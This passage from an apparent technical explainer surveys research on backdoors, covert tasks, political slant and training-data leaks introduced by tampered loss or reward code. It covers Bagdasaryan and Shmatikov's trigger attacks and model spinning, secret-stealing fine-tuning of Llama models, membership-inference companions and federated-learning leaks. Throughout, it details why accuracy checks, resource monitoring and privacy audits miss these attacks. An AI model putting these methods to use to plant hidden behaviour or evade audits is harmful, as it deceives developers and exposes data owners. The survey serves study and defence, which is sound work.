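This experiment also requires more of the attacker than the others do. The covert loss needs the identities of the people in each photo, which a head count doesn't provide. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the code could read identities from the images' metadata or run its own face classifier. They also chose four people with more than 90 photos each, but a truly blind attacker could not check whether the victim's data held that many photos of a target.

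The review classifier used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, with 82 million weights. It trained on 10,000 film reviews to label each one as positive or negative. The altered code replaced a random part of some reviews with the name of Ed Wood, a director reputed to be the worst of all time, and labelled the results positive. The resulting model classified 98% of reviews containing his name as positive. The ordinary model did so for 53%, presumably because about half of the reviews were favourable.

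In this attack, the attacker doesn't have to modify the input after training, because any review that mentions Ed Wood triggers the backdoor. The resulting bias is tied to a single topic and barely affects overall accuracy, since only a few of the 5,000 test reviews mention him. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made this change to the loss in a copy of the transformers library, and the altered code passed all of the library's unit tests.

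### Did the adaptive weights matter?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov present MGDA as central to the attack, and they tested it on the digit reader, which had three losses to balance. They compared it with a fixed weight of about a third for each loss:

| | Read the number | Multiply | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 95.76% | 0.99% | 9.59% |
| Fixed equal weights | 94.48% | 94.03% | 93.13% |
| MGDA | 96.04% | 95.47% | 95.17% |

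The paper describes the gain in main-task accuracy as at least 3%, but its table shows a difference of only about 1.6 percentage points. On the covert tasks, MGDA leads by 1.4 points for multiplication and 2.0 for addition. The model trained with MGDA is also slightly better than the ordinary one at reading numbers, but the difference is small enough that chance could explain it.

The equal fixed weights did surprisingly well. The argument against fixed weights is that a poor choice can stop a model from learning one of its tasks, yet these gave more than 93% on all three without tuning. That may have been luck, and equal weights could have done worse with a covert loss on a very different scale. But for this model at least, an attacker would have succeeded without MGDA.

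Research on ordinary multi-task training also gives reason to doubt that the adaptive method is essential. Sener and Koltun reported that their version of MGDA clearly outperformed all the methods they compared it with. Four years later, Kurin and colleagues tested MGDA and several rival algorithms against a plain sum of the losses, and none consistently beat it. On Multi-MNIST, a two-digit dataset like the one used for the digit reader, the algorithms' confidence intervals overlapped. They also cite work that matched such algorithms by tuning fixed weights.

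These findings don't transfer directly to a blind attack. Kurin and colleagues got their results with standard techniques against overfitting, which a developer can choose but an attacker who controls only the loss code can't. The attacker also can't do the repeated runs needed to tune the weights. In addition, the tasks in their tests didn't include a trigger that reverses the correct answer. The best argument for MGDA is that it spares the attacker from guessing the weights, since there is little evidence that it produces much better backdoors.

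### Extra time and memory

The second task adds computation, which runs on the victim's computers. Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch. The altered loss needs another forward pass for the examples with the trigger. MGDA needs two more backward passes, because it has to compute the gradient of each loss separately before it can set the loss weights.

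The extra passes also use memory, because each forward pass stores its own computational graph. The altered code can save time by reusing weights it has already computed, or by waiting until the model has nearly finished learning its main task. In the run that trained an ImageNet model from scratch, the attack began only when the loss fell below 2.

For the review classifier, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a version of the attack with considerably less time and memory overhead. It alters only 10% of the batches and replaces half of the examples in each with covert ones, so the number of examples and batches stays the same. With 10,000 reviews and batches of 32, it would alter about 31 batches per epoch and replace about 500 reviews, or 5% of the total. Across their test runs, main-task accuracy ranged from 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack and from 90.4% to 91.2% with it. The ranges overlap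 so much that a developer could hardly tell the runs apart by accuracy.

Even the full version may go unnoticed. A developer can recognise a slow run only if they know how long it should take, which depends on the hardware, the batch size and many other settings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that developers can detect an attack from resource use only when the model has a stable, known baseline, which many popular libraries lack.

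Memory becomes a bigger obstacle as models grow. In a common 16-bit format, one complete gradient for a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, and MGDA needs one for each loss. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) calls this "prohibitively expensive at LLM scale" and proposes resolving conflicts in small blocks of the gradient, so that no language's complete gradient has to be stored in memory. The paper is about training one model on several languages, not attacks, but it suggests that the memory problem has engineering solutions.

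With fixed weights, the software adds up the losses and runs a single backward pass, which avoids the extra computation MGDA needs. Kurin and colleagues make this point in defence of the plain sum. The digit reader lost little accuracy with fixed weights, so the amount of computation MGDA needs on a large model would not rule out a cruder attack that uses them.

### What a blind attacker has to guess

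The attack is less general than the word "blind" suggests, because the attacker has to know the task and the kind of data to write code that inserts a suitable trigger and produces a suitable label. A white pixel is useless as a trigger if the photos show Arctic snow, and code that adds the digits of a label is useless if someone uses the library to classify reviews.

Network design can also interfere, because ResNet18 and many similar networks update running statistics with each batch, and a batch in which every image has the same label can distort them. The attacker has to anticipate such details without testing the code on the victim's system, whereas Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran every experiment themselves and could see what worked. For example, they could set the starting point for the ImageNet attack because they knew its training schedule. They also describe a way for the code to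 detect from the loss curve that training is slowing down, so the attacker would not have to guess when to start.

All of the models were classifiers that chose from a fixed list of answers, and the largest had 82 million weights. A chatbot has billions of weights and writes open-ended text. The combined loss works the same way for a chatbot in principle, but these experiments can't show how much of a covert task a language model would learn, or how much its ordinary performance would drop.

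### Evidence from large language models

Most research on backdoors in large language models concerns attacks other than changes to the loss code. *AKRASIA* (2026), in its overview of the field, lists attacks through training data, fine-tuning, changes to a model's weights and changes to its internal activity, but has no separate entry for the loss code.

Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, study models that secretly memorise training examples and reproduce them on command. They list a tampered loss function as one way an attacker might achieve this, but their language-model test assumed that a company had fine-tuned its model on infected training data. The test therefore shows that a language model can learn such a task, but not that an altered loss function can add it.

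The most direct demonstration is a preprint by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*. They assume that a company downloads a language model together with the code that runs it, then fine-tunes the model on private data. The company writes its own training scripts, but the downloaded code secretly adds a second loss that makes the model memorise passwords and similar secrets.

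Their main test used a version of Llama 3.2 with about 3 billion weights, nearly 40 times as many as the review classifier. They planted artificial secrets that made up about 0.37% of the text, then fine-tuned the model separately on programming tasks, medical questions and text summaries. Counting only exact matches, they recovered 98.4% of the secrets from the programming model, 100% from the medical one and 99.1% from the summariser by querying the finished models. Scores on the main tasks were 1.0% to 2.9% lower than after clean fine-tuning, and training took 13.8% longer.

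The attack also worked on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, recovering at least 98.8% of the secrets. Most scores on the main task fell by less than 4%, but one fell by 6.0% and another rose by 1.8%.

A model can secretly learn only a limited amount. When Li and colleagues increased the share of secrets to 0.68% of the text, recovery fell to 66.9% for the 3-billion-weight model and to 84.8% for a version of Llama with 8 billion weights. Larger models may have more room for a covert task, but two models are too few to establish this.

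This attacker needs more access than the one in the earlier work, because collecting the secrets requires seeing the finished model's answers. The covert task, memorising short strings, is also quite narrow. The experiment doesn't test whether an altered loss could as easily teach a chatbot to slant its advice or serve someone else's interests.

The demonstration covers fine-tuning, the cheapest stage to test. There appears to be no published case of someone adding a covert task to a large language model by tampering with the loss code in pretraining or the reward code in reinforcement learning. This may be due more to cost than to difficulty, since few researchers outside the large AI companies could afford to pretrain such a model just to attack it.

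## How an altered loss leads a model to biased or wrong conclusions

The covert tasks in those experiments ran only when a trigger appeared. An altered loss can also bias a model's answers to ordinary inputs by changing the penalty for each kind of error.

### Changing what an error costs

Take the one-weight model again, with outcomes of 10 and 20. Under mean squared error its best prediction is 15. Now suppose someone cuts the second outcome's weight to a quarter. Apart from a constant factor, the loss becomes

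L(θ) = (θ − 10)² + ¼(θ − 20)²

and the best prediction falls to 12. There θ is 2 away from the first outcome and 8 away from the second, and a quarter of 8 balances the 2. The model predicts what it would have predicted from data with four 10s for every 20, although nobody touched the data. Such weights also have honest uses, such as correcting for a group that is over-represented in the data.

A loss can also charge more for errors in one direction than in the other. Suppose a model has to give a single estimate for nine building projects that cost 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 million. If the loss is the absolute error, the best estimate is the median, 5. A quantile loss instead charges

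τ(y − q) when the cost y is above the estimate q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) when it is below

With τ = 0.25, each million of overestimate adds three times as much to the loss as a million of underestimate. The total loss is 10 for an estimate of 5 million, 8.25 for 4 million, 7.5 for 3 million and 7.75 for 2 million, so the estimate that minimizes the loss is now 3 million. Six of the nine projects cost more than that.

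A shop that loses more on unsold stock than on missed sales has a good reason to want low forecasts, and this loss would produce them. Someone who wanted expensive projects to win approval could use the same formula to make cost forecasts too low. The average absolute error would rise from about 2.2 million to 2.7 million, but a developer would notice a problem only if they knew that 2.2 million was achievable.

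Both of these changes affect every prediction, but a conditional term applies only when an input concerns a chosen topic or group. Suppose contractors A and B have each completed nine projects, with the same costs as before, and the loss code uses the quantile loss for A and the absolute error for B. A model that is given the contractor's name will predict 3 for A and 5 for B, making A look much cheaper even though the two records are identical.

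This works only if the model's inputs distinguish the two contractors, even though the loss code can use information that the model never receives. If the inputs include neither the name nor anything that reveals it, the model has to use one estimate for both contractors, and the total loss is lowest at 4.

### What an average can hide

Conditional harm is hard to see in an overall score. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for everyone, and an altered loss then costs a subgroup that makes up 5% of the test cases 20 points of accuracy:

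| | Test cases | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 950 | 855 (90%) | 855 (90%) |
| Subgroup | 50 | 45 (90%) | 35 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 890 (89%) |

Errors in the subgroup triple from 5 to 15, but average accuracy falls by only one point. On a test of this size, chance alone can easily move the average that much. If accuracy for everyone else happened to rise by about a point, the average wouldn't fall at all.

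Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, built a similar disparity into models that answer questions about images. Their loss has a term for ordinary inputs, which trains the model to answer correctly. For inputs with a trigger it has two more terms, one favouring correct answers for one group and the other favouring an answer of the attacker's choice for the other group. (They also add terms that act on the model's internal representations.)

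In one test, Luo and Shu attacked a model with 7 billion weights that diagnosed skin lesions, aiming to make it answer melanoma for women when a trigger was present. After two further rounds of training, the model was right for 62% of women and 93% of men with the trigger. Without the trigger, it was right for about 96% of women and 95% of men, a gap of 0.6 points. That gap had been 8.4 points just after the attack, so comparing accuracy by sex at that stage could have raised suspicion. Luo and Shu also altered 10% of the training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the altered loss.

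A drop in overall accuracy can reveal harm to one group. *BadFair* (2024), which used poisoned data to produce group-specific errors, mentions earlier attacks on fairness that cut accuracy by more than 10%. To keep the average looking normal, an attacker has to preserve the results for everyone else. In Luo and Shu's loss, the terms for ordinary inputs and for the favoured group do this.

Performance measures can also miss damage in systems that learn from rewards. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) analyses algorithms that repeatedly choose among options, such as which advertisement to show, and learn from the reward each choice brings. The usual measure is regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. The paper describes a manipulation of the rewards that mainly damages fairness, and argues that regret alone can't capture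 that damage. The result is a worst case, because the attacker in the analysis knows the true reward for every option.

### Summaries with a slant

Anyone with the correct labels can count errors such as a wrong diagnosis or the "positive" label that the film-review classifier gave to negative reviews mentioning Ed Wood. Bias in summaries is harder to detect this way, because a news article has many acceptable summaries and an attacker can train a model to prefer the flattering ones.

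Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, call this model spinning. They add a second model to the training process, for example a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative. It reads the summariser's output, and its verdict becomes part of the loss:

ℓ = αL(x, y) + (1 − α)M(x\*, z) + (1/c)[αL(x\*, y\*) + (1 − α)M(x, z̄)]

L is the ordinary loss for summaries, and M is the loss based on the classifier's output. Each article x has a human-written summary y, and x\* and y\* are copies with a chosen name inserted. The attacker wants the sentiment z, and z̄ is its opposite. The first term trains the model to summarise ordinary articles well, and the second trains it to express z when the name appears. The terms in brackets, which have smaller weights, keep summaries accurate when the name appears and stop the slant from spreading to other articles.

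The classifier reads words, but the summariser produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Picking actual words would break the chain of derivatives that backpropagation needs, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the classifier a blend of all the possible words, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient can then flow back through the classifier, which stays fixed, into the summariser. The method needs no slanted summaries as examples, so it works even for a new politician or product that has no flattering coverage to copy.

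The main experiments used a summariser with 140 million weights, about 204,000 BBC articles and the trigger word "Bolshevik". The translation models were smaller and had their own trigger words. In the table, quality is overlap with a human-written text (ROUGE-1 for summaries, BLEU for translations), and slant is the percentage of outputs that the classifier judged to have the intended property. Each cell lists results for the ordinary model, the altered model without the trigger and the altered model with it, in that order.

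| Task and intended slant | Quality | Outputs with the slant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, positive | 41.7 / 41.9 / 40.2 | 41.2 / 40.3 / 65.3 |
| Summaries, toxic | 41.7 / 41.9 / 40.3 | 31.3 / 31.3 / 48.9 |
| Summaries, suggesting "success" | 41.7 / 40.8 / 38.8 | 14.6 / 15.0 / 43.4 |
| German to English, chosen sentiment | 39.4 / 39.4 / 32.1 | 31.2 / 31.5 / 53.6 |
| Russian to English, chosen sentiment | 29.7 / 29.4 / 25.2 | 34.5 / 34.5 / 48.1 |

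The summaries lost little quality, even when the trigger appeared. Translations lost more, probably because the texts were so short that changing one word could change their meaning. Other triggers also worked, but "Mozilla" raised the share of positive summaries by 29.5 percentage points and "David Attenborough" by only 8.4.

The change in tone can be slight. For an article about an escaped lion, the ordinary model wrote that a three-year-old lion had escaped from a national park. The positive version called it a "badass lion", and the negative version added that a lion had mauled a woman a week earlier. ROUGE measures overlapping words, so it can't detect whether a summary is unfair or false.

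The terms in brackets are essential. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed them, the classifier classified 99.5% of the summaries with the trigger as positive, but their quality score fell to 1.8. The model had learned to produce text that the classifier rated as positive but that was useless as a summary, and any reader would have noticed.

The results are weaker than they appear in the table. The same classifier trained the model and scored its outputs, and nobody tested whether human readers noticed the slant or found it persuasive. On a collection from 38 news publishers, the share of positive summaries rose by only 2.5 percentage points. On patents, the share of positive summaries fell from 83.6% to 44.3% when the trigger was absent, so the attack also spoiled ordinary outputs. The method also adds altered copies of the training examples, so it changes the training data as well as the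 loss formula.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a countermeasure that requires only querying the finished model, and the tester doesn't need to know what the slant is. The tester lists names that someone might want to promote or attack, inserts each one into a set of test articles, and measures how much the summaries change on average. A name that changes the summaries far more than the others do is suspicious.

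They tried this on three models with different slants, all triggered by "Twitter", using a list of 40 large company names. The test identified the trigger each time, though "Facebook" also scored high on a spun model, probably because the model represents the two names similarly. The test can't find a trigger that isn't on the list, and each added name requires running the model on the whole test set again.

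### Slant through a reward

Those models are small and old by current standards. Recent experiments with larger language models have mostly altered the reward or the preferences behind it, and several used methods simple enough to compare with the one-weight example.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 separately scored behaviours and used 89 of them in a reward, calculated as a weighted sum of an answer's scores. They then raised the weight on conservative arguments, lowered the weight on liberal arguments by the same amount and left the other weights unchanged. They fine-tuned the model on the candidate answer with the highest reward for each question.

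All three models tested, with 12 to 20 billion weights, became more conservative as the change in weights grew. The shift also appeared on political topics left out of the training. Across the range of weight changes, the models' political lean varied about as much as it does among existing commercial and open models. Harmfulness and scores on general tests of knowledge and instruction following stayed relatively stable, so a developer who checked only those would probably have missed the political shift.

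The researchers made these changes openly, to give developers more control. Their method differs from reinforcement learning, which might push a model further or in unexpected directions. But the experiment shows that changing two numbers in a reward can shift a fairly large language model's politics without new preference data.

Biased comparisons can also bias the reward model trained on them. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues flipped a growing share of preferences about job recommendations towards gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations, including for films, which were not in the training. The recommendations changed little with the reward built from separate behaviours. That reward scored whether men and women were treated differently but not which sex benefited, so it could not learn the stereotype directly.

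Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* that a model can become biased even if the people or models comparing its answers don't favour the bias. They trained a model to write better answers when it used the word "AI" and worse ones when it didn't. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer contained the word and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse was true in 0.12%. The reward model learned to give higher scores for the word as well as for quality. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

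Hahm and colleagues also tested nine other slants, including sexism, promotion of brands such as Nike, and self-preservation. For these they only selected the highest-scoring of up to 16 answers and did no further training, but each slant still became more common. The starting models were built to link slant with quality, and the researchers leave open whether such a link forms in normal training. When they used the slanted preferences to train two ordinary models without that link, the effect was much smaller. The word's frequency rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

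The reward model in this experiment minimised the standard preference loss, and the problem came from the content of the comparisons. Checking the loss formula against the declared one would therefore find no alteration.

Some developers want a partisan model. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which simulates negotiations between political parties, first fine-tunes a model on partisan answers. Ordinary cross-entropy loss makes those answers more likely, but the model still reverts to neutral answers under pressure. A second stage uses direct preference optimization, a loss that makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The rejected answers are neutral or opposing, so training pushes the model away from neutrality. This is an approved objective in a simulation that everyone knows to be partisan.

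### Is consistent bias easy to find?

Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least concerning way to subvert an AI model. They argue that such bias appears consistently rather than only when triggered, so evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking the model about politically sensitive topics. In their view, the main obstacle is institutional, and governments need staff, evaluations and purchasing rules. Their argument concerns poisoned data, but it applies equally well to an altered loss, because the evaluator sees only the finished model.

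The argument is convincing for a broad slant. Changing the weights in Gaebler and colleagues' reward shifted answers across many topics, and a set of political questions was enough to measure the shift. But the evaluator has to ask questions whose answers can be compared. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matched requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and gave a shorter, more qualified answer. Either reply might look reasonable alone, and the difference is clear only when the two are compared.

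None of the leading models scored above 48% on their measure of even-handed framing, where higher is better. An AI judge produced the scores, and the measure assumes that paired subjects deserve the same treatment, which people may dispute. The result still supports part of Banerjee and Aarne's case, since a consistent slant is visible when the answers are taken together, and a test that checks one answer at a time could miss it.

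Bias that depends on a trigger is harder to detect. Banerjee and Aarne agree, and class such behaviour as a backdoor, so a spun summariser is not a counterexample to their claim. But the line between a biased topic and a trigger is blurry. A slant in favour of a president would show up in almost any political evaluation, but the same slant in favour of a town council candidate probably wouldn't. Once an evaluator suspects the right name, confirming the bias is fairly easy. With 41% of the ordinary model's summaries positive and 65% of the altered model's, about a hundred summaries from each would normally be enough to show the difference.

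Bias may also spread beyond its intended topic, which would make it easier for an evaluator to detect. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on left-leaning or right-leaning answers about economics, and the model's views moved in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. The study changed the training data rather than the loss. An attacker who controls the loss can add a term that penalizes such spreading. Model spinning does this, and in its main test the share of positive summaries for inputs without the trigger stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

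A bias can also be consistent but affect a group too small for anyone to examine. In the earlier table, an evaluator who scored the 50 subgroup cases separately would see accuracy fall from 90% to 70%, but may not know which group to score. Splitting 1,000 cases by two sexes, six age bands and 20 regions gives 240 groups with about four cases each. One extra error in a group of four lowers its accuracy by 25 percentage points, so by chance, many groups would look badly treated. Finding the group that is actually affected would take far more data or a good guess.

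Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that every answer on a political topic takes some position, and that even silence can help one side. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that neutral procedures, aims and effects can't all be achieved together. Both papers still allow that a system can be more or less neutral.

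*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) suggests defining a neutral answer as one that people on opposing sides approve of equally, at the highest level of equal approval available. Researchers can test this with surveys. An answer could meet this standard but fail the standard of matched treatment, or the reverse. In Phan and colleagues' training method, the reward for framing is highest at the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer, so whoever picks the samples decides what the method treats as neutral.

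*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that the wording of the prompt changed models' scores on a standard test of political leaning, while the political content of fine-tuning data made no distinct difference. This finding is hard to reconcile with Graham and colleagues' results, unless the test is too crude to detect the shifts they measured.

Someone looking for tampering can avoid much of this dispute by checking whether the model differs from one trained on the declared objective. The rise in positive summaries from 41% to 65% is a change, whatever the ideal percentage is. But the comparison requires a trusted model, and for a large language model that could mean paying for a second training run.

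## How an altered loss makes a model leak its training data

A hospital that runs someone else's training code on its patients' records can use a computer with no network connection, so that the code cannot send the records anywhere. But the finished model leaves that computer, and an altered loss can make the model contain some of the records.

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, tested several ways to make a model leak its training data. Their attacker supplies the training code and, like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's, is blind during training. But after training, this attacker either gets the model's weights, for example because the owner publishes them, or can only send the model inputs and read its answers. The face counter that secretly identified four people, by contrast, leaked information about new photos rather than its training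 data.

### Storing data in the weights

Networks usually have more weights than their task requires, and the spare capacity can hold data. Suppose a model predicts the sum of its two weights, and the best prediction is 15. The weights could be 7 and 8, 20 and −5, or −5 and 20. These pairs predict equally well but have different signs, so the signs can record a message. The signs can't record every message, because two negative weights can't add up to 15.

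Song and colleagues' altered loss controls the signs with an added penalty:

P = (λ/n) × Σᵢ max(0, −θᵢsᵢ)

Here n is the number of weights, θᵢ is one of them, and sᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on one bit of the secret data. A weight whose sign matches sᵢ adds nothing to the penalty, while one with the wrong sign adds more the further it is from zero. If the secret is (+1, −1), weights of 7 and 8 have a penalty of 4λ, while 20 and −5 have none, so training favours the second pair. The attacker reads the secret data from the signs of the finished weights.

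Another version stores data in the values of the weights. The altered loss falls as the weights become more strongly correlated with a list of secret numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in some training photos. The attacker rescales the finished weights to the range of pixel values and gets approximate copies of the photos. This method uses one weight per pixel, while storing a pixel's full brightness in the signs of the weights uses eight but gives more accurate copies.

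Small errors do more damage to text than to pictures. With the sign method, Song and colleagues stored each word as a 17-bit position in a vocabulary, so one wrong sign produced an unrelated word. In one recovered film review, "female trouble" became "bloch trouble".

Song and colleagues point out that a data holder could mistake either of these terms for ordinary regularisation. But unlike ordinary regularisation, these terms depend on the secret, which the code has to take from the training data.

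An attacker who expects to get the weights may not need to change the declared loss, because tampering with another part of the training software can be enough. In another test, the code overwrote the last binary digits of each weight after training finished. These digits hardly affect predictions, so a text classifier could store 70% of its training documents in them with almost no change in accuracy.

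### Sending data out through labels

An attacker who can only query the model has to get the data from its answers. For this case, Song and colleagues' code creates synthetic examples, such as black images with a single bright pixel, and gives them labels that encode the secret data. The labels are unrelated to the images, so the model can only memorise them. The attacker later recreates the images, sends them to the model and decodes the data from its answers.

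This is slow because each label carries little information. A model with eight categories can convey three bits per answer, since 2³ = 8. A greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels, and even with only 16 levels of brightness, each pixel takes four bits, so the picture takes 4,096 bits, or 1,366 labels. Fifty such pictures would need about 68,000 synthetic examples, all of which the model has to memorise while also learning its main task.

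Song and colleagues stored two bits in each label of an object recogniser with ten categories. Recovering 25 pictures took 49,000 synthetic examples, about as many as the real ones, and recovering 50 took 98,000. A classifier that labelled faces as male or female could convey only one bit per answer, so recovering 17 larger pictures took 170,000 synthetic examples. Adding categories helps only up to a point. A face recogniser with over 500 possible answers could in theory convey more than eight bits per answer, but training failed to converge when the labels carried more than four.

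The table compares the methods. Each cell gives the number of images stored, the average error per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, and the model's accuracy on its main task. Without an attack, accuracy was 92.9% for the object recogniser and 97.4% for the gender classifier.

| Where the data is | What the attacker needs | Object recogniser | Gender classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of weights | The weights | 455 / 29.9 / 91.1% | 200 / 15.0 / 97.3% |
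| Signs of weights | The weights | 56 / 3.5 / 92.3% | 25 / 0.15 / 97.5% |
| Labels | Answers only | 50 / 8.1 / 91.5% | 17 / 11.4 / 96.9% |

The label attack changes the code that generates extra training examples, not the loss formula. Altered loss code could create the same examples, as it does when it adds a backdoor. A language model's answer can also hold far more than a few bits, which helps explain how Li and colleagues recovered whole passwords from fine-tuned models.

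### Revealing who was in the data

Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a record was in its training data. This may be all an attacker needs, even without the record's contents. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, someone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. Membership takes only one bit per record to encode, so a model might have room to leak it for every record it trained on.

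Ordinary models already leak some information about which records they were trained on, because their loss tends to be lower on those records. An attacker can pick a threshold and guess that any record with a loss below it was in the training data. To improve the guess, attackers often train "shadow models", some with a given record and some without, and check which group's outputs on that record are more like the target model's.

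Researchers usually report the share of training records that a test detects when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of other records. The false-positive rate has to be low because most of the records tested were usually not used in training. Suppose an attacker tests a million records, 10,000 of which were used in training. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test wrongly flags 990 records. If it detects 13% of the training records, it also correctly flags 1,300, so 57% of its flags are right. If it detects 99%, that figure rises to 91%. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the test would wrongly flag 99,000 records and be of little use even if it detected every training record.

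Chen and Pattabiraman (2025) adapted the label attack for this purpose in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*. Their altered loss code pairs each training record with an image of random noise generated from a digital fingerprint of the record. It computes the loss on both, so the model learns the record as usual and also memorises the noise image. To test whether a record was in the training data, the attacker recreates its noise image and queries the model with it. An unusually low loss means that the model was trained on the noise image, and therefore on the record.

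The attacker needs an exact copy of the record, so the attack can confirm that a known record was in the training data but can't reveal an unknown one.

Chen and Pattabiraman tested image classifiers on five datasets, including traffic signs and tissue samples from colorectal cancer. Average detection rates at 0.1% false positives were:

| Training | Members detected |
|---|---|
| Untampered | 13% |
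| Poisoned with mislabelled data | 32% |
| Basic change to the loss | 52% |
| Full attack | Over 99% |

The 52% isn't directly comparable with the 13% and 32% above it. It covers a wider range of networks and dataset sizes, and the researchers measured it without shadow models, which the other two figures relied on. On one dataset, shadow models raised detection for the data-poisoned model from 0.55% to 35%. The table may therefore understate how much the basic change to the loss adds.

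The attacks also differed greatly in how much they reduced accuracy. Data poisoning lowered it by 46.5 percentage points on average, which would make most models useless. The basic loss change increased the number of errors by about 16%, so a model that had been wrong on 12% of images would be wrong on about 14%. The full attack lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points on average, and by 2.9 in the worst case.

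### How much the loss does alone

The full attack changes the network's architecture as well as its loss, so its 99% figure does not show what the altered loss can do alone. Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network using the average and spread of a whole batch. When a batch mixes photos with random noise, those statistics suit neither, and the network learns both less well. Chen and Pattabiraman added a second set of normalisation layers for the companions. These layers increased the number of weights by only 0.15% on average, but someone could find them by comparing the architecture with the approved one.

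An appendix reports attempts to get the same result without changing the architecture, by adjusting the balance between the ordinary loss and the companion loss. These tests used one set of small photos and networks with 1.5 million to 36 million parameters. With equal weights on the two losses, the attack detected 34% of training-set members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. MGDA, the method that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used to set the balance during training, raised this to 41%. The best of several fixed weights reached 67%.

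Accuracy fell by 2.4 points with MGDA and 3.5 points with the best fixed weights, compared with 0.6 points for the full attack. Chen and Pattabiraman chose the fixed weights by testing which leaked the most, so a blind attacker would have to find good weights using their own similar data. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.01%, detection fell to 20% with MGDA and 41% with fixed weights, compared with 96% for the full attack.

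They also attacked a network built without normalisation layers. Detection rose from 10% to 48%, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. An altered loss can therefore increase this kind of leak several times over, but for the image networks tested, near-certain detection also required a change to the architecture.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because the researchers left text to future work. Language models usually normalise each example separately, so mixing text with noise might cause less trouble. The networks also need enough capacity to memorise the companions. Detection stayed above 99% for a network with 1.5 million weights but fell to 45% for one with about 0.6 million.

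### Why privacy audits miss the leak

A careful data holder might run a membership test on the finished model before releasing it. Standard tests query the model with the training records or slightly changed versions of them. On these tests, Chen and Pattabiraman's altered models had an average detection rate of 12.9%, about the same as the 13.0% for untampered models. The extra leak appears only when someone queries the model with the companions, which an auditor who doesn't know about the altered code has no reason to generate.

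Poisoning the data with mislabelled examples doesn't have this advantage, because it makes the model's answers to the original records leak more, and any auditor who has those records can measure the increase.

A compromised model can even do better in an audit than an ordinary one. The SELENA defence trains a model to respond to its training examples as it would to unseen ones. When Chen and Pattabiraman combined it with their attack, a standard audit detected only 1.7% of members, but the attack still identified 99.7% through the companions because SELENA protected only the original records.

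A membership audit can therefore detect a leak, but a low score doesn't rule one out. Chen and Pattabiraman suggest that audits might take the training code into account, though they expect malicious code to be hard to recognise. They also suggest slightly modifying the records. Changing one pixel gives an image a completely different fingerprint, so an attacker who holds the original would generate the wrong companion. This defeats their attack, but another attack might generate companions without needing an exact copy.

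The attack slows training because it runs the network on twice as many images. In one test, average training time rose from 85 minutes to 165. Replacing 30% of the training images with companions at each step, instead of adding a companion for every image, cut this to 108 minutes, and the attack still detected 99.8% of members. The researchers tested the attack on their own models. They say that, as far as they know, neither they nor earlier researchers have carried out such an attack on a real public codebase.

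### Training on data that stays with its owners

Federated learning aims to train a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. A central server sends the model to many clients, such as hospitals or phones. Each client trains it on local data and returns the changed weights, which the server combines. Clients never send their raw data, but if the server also supplies the training code, that code can encode local data in the weights they return.

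*Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a hidden second network that reuses every other weight of the main one. The hidden network takes a code for a number as input and outputs a picture. The altered code alternates between training the main network on the client's data and training the hidden one to output picture 1 for the code for 1, picture 2 for the code for 2, and so on. The added loss is the difference between the hidden network's output and the real training picture. When the weights arrive, the server picks out the hidden network and enters each code in turn to recover the training pictures.

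In tests with 20 clients, the attack recovered all 512 of the small pictures it targeted on one dataset and about 506 of 512 on another. Copies were almost perfect for up to 128 pictures, but quality fell as the number grew. On the first dataset, the average similarity score was 0.93 for 256 pictures and 0.79 for 512, where 1 means identical. The attack could recover up to about 64 larger pictures. These figures are well above the few dozen that Song and colleagues recovered through labels, mainly because the server receives the weights and doesn't have to extract the data one answer at a time.

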